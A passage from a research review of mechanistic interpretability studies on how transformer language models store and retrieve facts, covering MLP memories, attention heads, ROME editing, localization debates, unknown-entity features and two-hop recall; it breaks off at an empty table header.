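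The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into scores over the vocabulary and checked whether the top-scoring token matched the next word in the text that most activated the neuron. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers, but the rate reached 3.5% in the upper layers, far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any neuron in it.

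These results make it plausible that MLP layers store facts, but the experiment studied text patterns in general and did not test facts. The results also give little reason to expect one neuron per fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes a "knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the layer.

### The three steps of recall

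*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) bases the three-step account on about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

The model first enriches its representation of the subject with related information. The researchers applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose from layer to layer to nearly 50%, whereas the average of the subject's initial token vectors gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL. When they set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention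 layers reduced it by less than 30%.

For the second step, they used attention knockout to stop the final token from attending to other tokens in a range of layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45% at the most sensitive layers. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, and the most sensitive layers came later. So the final token receives the relation before the critical information about the subject. This order also held when the prompt mentioned the relation first.

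The third step is extraction. The researchers converted the output of each attention layer at the final token into vocabulary scores and checked whether the model's eventual answer ranked first. In GPT-2 XL, it ranked first in at least one attention layer on 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When the researchers blocked the subject's tokens, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. The answer's average rank in the subject's own representation was about 1,000, so the heads were not just copying the most prominent item.

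Some heads also seem to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, applying a head's matrices to one of the subject's initial token vectors ranked the answer in the top ten. The split between MLP layers that store facts and heads that move them is therefore only approximate.

I find the evidence for the second step the most direct because it comes from cutting specific connections. The evidence for enrichment is weaker. Wikipedia overlap measures only whether words are related to the subject, not whether the representation contains the fact, and a rank of 1,000 would be poor evidence that it contains the answer at all.

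### Reading the attribute with a linear map

The logit lens may simply be the wrong way to read the subject's representation. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried a different one for each relation. They looked for a matrix $W_r$ and a vector $b_r$ that turn the representation $s$ of any subject into the representation $o$ of its attribute:

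$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

If one such map works for many subjects, their representations already contain the attribute, and the model can extract it without another lookup. The maps beat random guessing throughout and predicted the model's output on most relations. Simpler versions, such as leaving $s$ unchanged, did worse, so the map needs both the matrix and the added vector.

The method fails on some relations, including a company's chief executive and the task a tool performs. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model decodes these facts in a more complicated, non-linear way. It may matter that nearly every company has its own chief executive, while in the easier relations a few sports or countries are the answers for many subjects.

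A working linear map, like an accurate probe, doesn't show that the model itself reads the attribute this way. But the product of an attention head's value and output matrices, $W_V W_O$, is also a linear map, so researchers can check whether the model's heads do something similar.

### Adding up partial evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the heads of Pythia-2.8b on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. They calculated how much each head directly adds to the score of each candidate answer. Since a head's output is a sum over earlier positions, they could also separate what it takes from the subject's tokens from what it takes from the relation's tokens. They found four kinds of contribution at the final token:

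- Subject heads read almost entirely from the subject and raise its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads read almost entirely from the relation. On "is in the country of", they raise many countries, and the subject makes little difference to which ones.
- Mixed heads read from both and tend to favour the right answer.
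- MLP layers raise many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one.

The right answer wins because it gets support from all of them. The following scores are invented, for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of":

| Candidate | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
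| Spain | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The subject heads alone would produce "Rome", and the relation heads alone would produce "Spain". Together they produce "Italy", which gets a probability of about 84% among these three candidates after the softmax. If every score doubled, that probability would rise to 98%. Wrong candidates therefore take little probability from the right one as long as its score is clearly higher.

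Pythia-2.8b's actual rankings for the Colosseum prompt fit this picture. It ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third, so the runners-up were another country and another fact about the Colosseum. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top relation heads with activations from other prompts, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that these heads don't depend on the subject. Preliminary results indicate that this is less true of larger models.

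The additive account changes the third step, in which the final token uses the relation to query the subject. Much of the selection instead happens without a query, because some components promote the subject's attributes and others promote answers of the right type. This may also explain why only 68.2% of prompts passed the extraction test in GPT-2 XL, since an attention layer can contribute to "Italy" without ranking it first.

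It also shows how the choice of measure can hide part of a mechanism. In the table, only the relation heads and the MLP layers favour countries over cities. But the relation heads contribute −1 to the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain", so by that measure they appear to work against the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the work on indirect object identification, where comparing "Mary" with "John" leaves out how the model comes to favour names over other words.

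They also suggest a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training on "A is B" teaches the model to enrich its representation at A and use heads to read B from it, which gives it no route from B to A. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since they did not train any models to test it.

The boundaries between the kinds of head are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a head counts as a subject head if it takes more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation, averaged over a relation's prompts. The dataset is small and consists mostly of facts with common, one-word answers. Chughtai and colleagues found the same kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but they did not measure how important each mechanism is.

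### Knowledge circuits

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the components it identifies can recall facts without the rest of the model, which none of the experiments above did. It covers 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 medium. Automatic circuit discovery with zero ablation produced circuits containing less than 10% of the model's graph.

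On the facts used to build the circuits, the full model had the right answer among its top ten tokens 98% of the time on average, and the circuits did 73% of the time. On other facts of the same kinds, the full model scored 44% and the circuits 47%. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. For some relations the circuit did much better than the full model, such as the languages of countries, where the circuit scored 75% and the full model 16%.

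Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit removes noise added by other components. But a top-ten score is lenient when there are few plausible answers. A circuit that made all the common languages more likely, as relation heads do, would often place the right one in the top ten without using the country. The comparison with random circuits doesn't rule this out, because random circuits fail to produce sensible answers of any kind. The circuits also didn't always carry over to new facts. On the colour of the inside of fruits, the full model scored 93% and the circuit 13%.

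Their example of "The official language of France is" shows how the parts may work together. A relation head in layer 14 attends to the relation and produces tokens such as "language". Another head in the same layer attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". The MLP layer at layer 17 receives both outputs, and after this layer "French" is the top token at the final position. Heads in layers 18 and 20 then raise its probability further.

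"France" has almost no probability at the final position in these layers, so Yao and colleagues conclude that the head extracts the language and does not carry the country's name forward for a later lookup. In GPT-2 small, however, the country's name appears at the final position before the capital overtakes it. The two mechanisms may coexist, since the experiments used different relations and different models.

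### Looking inside the lookup

The least understood part is how an MLP layer gets from the tokens of a name to a fact. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer this step neuron by neuron. They chose a task close to pure lookup, in which Pythia-2.8b is given an athlete's name and has to supply the sport (baseball, basketball or football). A first name or surname alone usually doesn't determine the sport, so the model has to combine the two.

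Nanda and colleagues narrowed the lookup of an athlete's sport down to a few early MLP layers at the last token of the name, but they could not explain what the neurons in those layers were doing. The work was spread over many neurons, and simple hypotheses about how it was divided did not hold up. The researchers argued that this difficulty may be unavoidable for memorised facts. No general rule connects names to sports, so the intermediate steps need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

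Beckmann's Michael Jordan example is an idealised version of this lookup. In it, the MLP layer's first matrix combines the two names and its second matrix retrieves the stored facts. Beckmann calls this operation feature recall. It doesn't require a dedicated neuron for Michael Jordan, because a matrix can also associate one direction in activation space with others.

The difficulty is that the two operations are mathematically the same. One can describe any matrix multiplication as combining inputs into each output or as retrieving a stored row for each input. Beckmann therefore proposes an empirical test. If $w_{ik}$ is the weight from input feature $i$ to output feature $k$, the ratio

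$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

is close to 1 when a single input dominates, which would indicate recall, and close to 0 when many inputs matter, which would indicate combination. Nobody has yet reported applying it to a trained model in this form, and it has a problem with common attributes. If 100 players' features each had a weight of 1 to "plays basketball", the ratio would be 0.01, although each connection is a clear case of recall.

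### Differences between model families

Choe and colleagues tested 17 models to see whether the standard account holds beyond the GPT family. Their main comparison uses GPT-2 XL and three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token did the most to recover the right answer, as the account predicts. Restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect in Qwen and DeepSeek, concentrated in one early layer.

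They conclude that Qwen-based models store factual associations in early attention layers. Because severing those outputs had little effect, they also ran their five-layer knockout and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia text about the subject. By this measure too, attention contributed more than the MLP layers in the Qwen-based models.

Attention may matter at this point without storing the facts. In the Michael Jordan example, an attention head has to move information from "Michael" to "Jordan" before any MLP layer can recognise the person, so disrupting that head would prevent recall even if the MLP layers held every fact. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the main comparison are also not independent cases, because the DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen retrained on DeepSeek outputs. The model families differ in their training data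 as well as their design, so the comparison can't establish that architecture is the cause.

### How recall develops during training

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) examines when these components take on their roles by comparing 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B with the finished model on 160 facts. On relations classed as location-based, such as capitals and company headquarters, the model reached 80% accuracy after about 100 billion tokens of training. On relations whose answer is a person's name, such as authors and chief executives, it took about 290 billion. By then the right name was usually among the top ten candidates, so the remaining problem was mostly ranking. Hakimi and colleagues think names were probably harder because the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places.

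To find the components involved, they traced contributions backwards from each predicted token and kept those above a threshold. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024. Most of the early ones were general heads, which contribute throughout the sentence. The number of heads that were active only when the model produced the answers for particular facts grew from 11 to 99.

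The heads specific to certain answers changed roles often. They kept their role from one snapshot to the next with a probability of 0.48, compared with 0.95 for general heads. Of the heads that were answer-specific in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only about a fifth were answer-specific in both. However, the last snapshot was taken after 838 billion tokens and the finished model had seen about 2.7 trillion, so the heads had a lot of training in which to change.

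The MLP layers looked much more stable. All 32 were active throughout, and most kept a general role, although several shifted towards producing answers around the time accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this stability may come from their method. They treated each MLP layer, which has thousands of neurons, as one component, and used a higher threshold for it than for heads. Individual neurons could have changed roles just as often without the results showing it. The tracing method also doesn't ablate components, so it estimates how much each one contributes without testing whether the model needs it.

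## Is a fact stored in one place?

The three-step account places fact lookup in the early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, but leaves open whether a single fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", is stored in specific neurons or a specific layer. Early work on neurons and on model editing suggested that researchers could find such locations. Later experiments showed that successful edits are poor evidence of where a fact is stored. The most recent ones suggest that several layers work together to produce a fact, and that the model often has alternative ways to produce it.

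### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT-base, an older 12-layer model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. For prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they used integrated gradients to score how much each of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons raises the probability of the right answer as its activation goes from zero to its normal value. A high-scoring neuron might respond to the prompt's wording instead of the fact, so they tried several wordings and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with different relations shared almost none of these neurons. The number per fact is small partly because the researchers adjusted the required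 share of wordings until the average fell between two and five.

Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. So the knowledge neurons do influence the answer, but the right answer keeps most of its probability without them.

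Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by changing the vectors these neurons add to the output. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Having a small set of high-scoring neurons is therefore not unique to facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that, for some facts, different wordings of the question lead to different neurons, so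 no fixed set belongs to the fact.

### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores one state at a time. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

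They then repeated the restoration with the MLP outputs at this token frozen at their noised values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. The low-layer states apparently matter because the middle MLP layers process them. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

On this basis, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the middle MLP layers store facts about the subject, and the standard account rests on this hypothesis. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well. Even the original hypothesis therefore placed facts in a range of layers and did not assign each fact to a single layer.

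To test the hypothesis, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by altering one matrix in one MLP layer. It treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector, and it has three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ for the subject, by averaging the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 short texts that end with the subject.
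2. Find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs it, while changing the model's general description of the subject as little as possible.
3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes which keys the layer normally receives, and including it keeps changes to other memories small. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text.

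They also built a dataset, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements for researchers to insert into a model. Each comes with paraphrases and with prompts about similar subjects, whose answers the edit should not change. If an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements. The first two columns show how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the third shows how often it still gives the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects.

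| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Unlike the other methods, ROME made edits that both carried over to other wordings and did little damage to similar facts. Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at every layer and token position. It worked best at the subject's last token, and the edits generalised best at layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

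The edits change less than one would expect from a change of belief. Meng and colleagues note that ROME works in one direction only, so an edit about the Space Needle does not change the model's output about Seattle's landmarks. Niu and colleagues tested whether an edit that changes Canada's capital to Rome also makes the model output that Rome is the capital of Canada. ROME failed this test, and it also failed when they replaced a word with a synonym, such as "toothache" with "tooth pain".

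Niu and colleagues also point out that Dai's group found facts in the top layers and Meng's group found them in the middle ones. The two results may be compatible, because Dai's group only scored neurons at the blank, where the answer appears, while Meng's result concerns the middle layers at the subject. Tracing again pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which examined a very different kind of model, one that fills in masked tokens over several rounds and can attend in both directions.

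### Tracing barely predicts where editing works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had used averages over many facts. It traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, the strongest effect was outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work better at layers where tracing shows a large effect for that fact.

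To measure an edit's success, they used the increase in the probability of the new answer as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

The correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

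These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The layer figure probably mainly reflects how badly ROME does at the last layer. But they got similar results with other measures of success, including tests on paraphrases and similar subjects, and with other editing methods, another dataset and GPT-2 XL.

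Inserting a falsehood is a different task from restoring a fact, so they also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model produce the right answer from a noised subject, as in causal tracing. Across all tasks and editing methods, the tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest for the task with the noised subject, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

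Hase and colleagues still see some value in causal tracing. It helped identify the subject's last token as important, and editing works better at that token on average. In their view, tracing shows which states carry information about a fact, which is a separate question from where a researcher can best change the model's answer. Their experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

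The best layer to edit can vary from fact to fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) used ROME to edit 82 facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English and measured how well the edits carried over to other languages. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24, and no single layer was best for more than 27 facts.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues therefore suggest that many layers could store a fact, even if only some actually do.

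*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which also described how patching along a direction can mislead, gives a more detailed explanation. Suppose layer 5 adds "Paris" to the residual stream at "Tower", and a head in layer 20 carries it to the end of the prompt. The MLP in layer 12 contributes nothing to this fact. But its input identifies the subject as the Eiffel Tower, so its neurons respond differently to this subject than to others. Its output also goes into the stream that the later head reads. ROME needs only these two conditions to make layer 12 add "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower appears.

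Experiments on GPT-2 XL supported this. In layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit was nearly equivalent to changing the layer's activations along a single direction. Much of the effect depended on a part of that direction that normally has no influence on the layer's output. Removing this part reduced the rewrite scores to below 0.001. An edit can legitimately create a new route to an answer, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the model used that route before the edit.

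Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads and truthful answers. They started with 16 heads in Alpaca-7B that a probe had identified as carrying information about truthfulness. Simple steering worked much better at these heads than at random ones, which looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was localised there. They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the random heads often did just as well. When they tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, they found five where editing that head alone could make the model about as truthful as editing all its heads. They didn't test recall of individual facts, but their results show why a successful edit needs to be compared with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere.

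### Computation paths and their alternatives

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ask, without using editing, which layers must process the subject before the model can give the right answer. They call a set of layers a minimal path if it is enough to produce the answer and no layer in it can be left out. They searched for minimal paths in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly with a single token.

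One example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". The first step finds the layer at which the necessary processing of the subject ends. An operation called "lock" copies the representation of "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all higher layers, which cancels any further processing at those tokens. Locking too early makes the model give a meaningless answer such as "The". In this example, layer 9 is the earliest layer that can be locked with the model still answering "German".

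The second step identifies which layers up to that point are necessary. It uses another prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". An operation called "isolate" passes Merkel's representation only through a chosen set of layers, while the layers in between receive the activations for Gates. The search starts with Merkel's initial vectors and skips as many layers as it can while still getting "German". Feeding the vectors directly into layer 5 produces "English", so that jump is too long, but feeding them into layer 4 produces "German". From layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search continues this way until locking the latest output is enough to produce the right answer.

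Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer found in the first step. This produced a different path for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. The table gives averages for both kinds of path. Path length counts the initial vectors as one step.

| | LLaMA, main | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, main | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
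| Last layer needed | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Failures after overwriting the finished representation | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Failures with only the finished representation intact | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

A typical fact depends on about five of LLaMA's 32 layers, or seven of Qwen's 36, so most facts are not looked up in a single layer. The claim that paths are non-contiguous holds better for Qwen, where 78.6% of main paths skip at least one layer. Only 33.1% do in LLaMA, where most facts depend on an unbroken series of early layers, roughly as the standard account would predict.

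The last two rows concern the subject's representation at the end of the path. When the researchers replaced it with the counterfactual one from that point on, the model failed in over 94% of cases, which is unsurprising if later heads read the answer from the subject's tokens. But the finished representation was often not enough by itself. LLaMA still failed on 44.5% of main paths when all the earlier layers held information about the wrong subject. Other tokens apparently read the subject's representation while it is still developing, so even the end of the path isn't the single place where the fact is stored.

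The researchers also combined the early part of one path with the later part of the other, and at least one such combination worked for about a third of prompts in each model. The alternative paths resemble the backup heads found in studies of self-repair, except that here the redundancy is in how the model processes the subject.

Hochman and colleagues use these results to explain why tracing and editing disagree. If a fact depends on a series of transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary stage, whether or not that stage contains the knowledge. This is plausible, but they did not run editing experiments to test it. Their explanation also doesn't fully account for ROME's success at nearly every layer of GPT-J, since those layers are probably not all necessary. The explanation by Makelov and colleagues seems more convincing for the unnecessary layers.

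The alternative paths are also less certain than the main ones. The greedy search takes the longest jump available at each step and never reconsiders, so it probably misses many other paths, and the number of alternatives it finds is a lower bound. But the researchers found these paths by intervening on the model, and they acknowledge that it may not use these layers to retrieve facts in normal runs. The alternative paths could be remnants of training. Their position also depends on the test. When the researchers stopped feeding the skipped layers information about the wrong subject, the average end of LLaMA's alternative paths moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73, while the main paths hardly changed.

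### What "stored" can mean

In the strictest sense, a fact is stored at one site if destroying that site removes the fact and leaves other facts intact, and if no other part of the model can supply it. None of these experiments shows this for any fact. Knowledge neurons come closest, but the right answer keeps about 70% of its probability without them.

A weaker claim than storage is that a site is a necessary stage in retrieving the fact. There is good evidence that the early and middle layers at the subject's last token are necessary in this way for many facts, at least on short prompts. But a necessary stage may only transform information that other layers supply, so finding one doesn't show where the information comes from.

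"Stored" can also describe a computation that is distributed over several layers and has spare routes. I think this fits the evidence best, although the evidence for spare routes comes mainly from two models of 8 billion parameters. If it is right, an edit meant to delete a fact might block the main route but leave an alternative intact. Hochman and colleagues did not test whether an edited model can still retrieve the old fact through an alternative route.

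## What happens when a fact is unknown, must be chained, or conflicts with the prompt?

Most of the recall experiments used prompts that required only one fact and did not contradict it, and that the model completed correctly. Ordinary questions are often harder because the model may never have learned the fact, it may need one fact to find another, or the prompt may contradict what is stored in the weights.

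### Recognising an unfamiliar name

A model trained only to continue text will complete "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with some sport, even if it has no information about him. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Without the chat format, it answered "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and named no sport. Something in the chat model must therefore distinguish people it has no information about, such as Batkin, from people it does, such as Michael Jordan.

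Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Gemma 2, an open-weight family from Google, using sparse autoencoders. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each sparse feature $j$, they measured how often it was active at the last token of known and of unknown names:

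$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8. The feature chosen for known entities was the one with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, and the feature for unknown entities was chosen the same way. The best features were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", so a small change to a famous name was enough to activate it.

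These features affect whether the chat model refuses. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the activations of Gemma 2 2B, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also refuse a question about a well-known player. But the vector they added was about twice as long as a normal residual stream vector, which is a very large disturbance. They also altered the weights so that no component could write along this direction, which is a better test of what the model relies on, and refusals became much rarer. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

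The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been taught to refuse. Their features still control refusals in the chat model, so refusal training probably reused an existing ability to recognise names.

The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads that carry attributes from the subject to the final token attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for well-known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it. But steering only slightly changed the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones.

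### Refusal as the default

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that the model refuses by default and that recognizing a name cancels the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found that the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features. A second group, for unfamiliar names, adds to their activation. The tokens of a name activate this second group directly, so the model apparently treats every name as unfamiliar until other features intervene. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. No features do this for Michael Batkin, so the "can't answer" group stays active.

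Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in the original model. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". Contrary to the account's prediction, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions that worked also needed strengths well above the features' normal activity, so they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

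The effect on attention in Gemma could be one of the missing parts, since attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed.

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known member of their group. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active on Karpathy's name, though more weakly. They inhibited the refusal, and the model gave a plausible title instead. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made it refuse, and activating them on the Batson prompt made it invent a paper.

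So the confident fabrication comes from a check that responds to the person rather than to the specific fact in question. The Gemma features have the same limitation because an entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right. Even a perfect detector of known entities would therefore fail to flag questions about attributes that the model gets wrong. In an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that predicted errors before the answer began, but only with moderate accuracy.

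### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some questions combine two facts, where the answer to the first is the subject of the second. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first retrieve Texas and then its capital, Austin. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which would produce the same output.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote capitals in general. Together, the two groups promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin". The "say a capital" features resemble the relation heads in Pythia-2.8b, which promote many answers of the right type whatever the subject is.

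They checked the links by inhibiting one group of features at a time:

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features and left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. The model then produced the capitals of other states.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

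The most informative test changed only the intermediate step, Texas. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and nothing in it pointed to Sacramento. Replacing Texas with a place that was not a US state also worked, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

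The experiment shows that the model can use the intermediate state, but not how much of the normal answer comes from this route rather than the shortcut.

### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples as successes, so they are easy to overinterpret. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, the reported findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

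Even with 30 million sparse features, the transcoder behind the graphs doesn't capture all of the model's activity. The graphs represent the rest as "error" nodes, which have no interpretation. The researchers then prune each graph and group the remaining features by hand, which removes more detail.

Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. An intervention fixes the activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento. That switch is good evidence for one mechanism on one prompt, but measuring how often models chain facts successfully requires larger samples.

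### When the second lookup starts too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-step queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and from him to Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped queries that a model still answered correctly without "Imagine" or without "the performer of". They then compared correct answers with failures, using only queries where the model could answer both single questions, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures.

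The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find out when the bridge entity appears. It takes the activation at one token, here "Imagine", and inserts it into a different prompt that leads the model to describe an entity. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the activation contained information about him. The test is lenient, since they tried many combinations of layers and sampled three outputs for each. It still found the bridge entity at this token in only 46 to 75% of the correctly answered queries, depending on the model.

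The table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity and the final answer first became readable. The last two columns concern a repair described below.

| Model | Bridge, correct cases | Bridge, failures | Answer, correct cases | Repaired at first-step token | Repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
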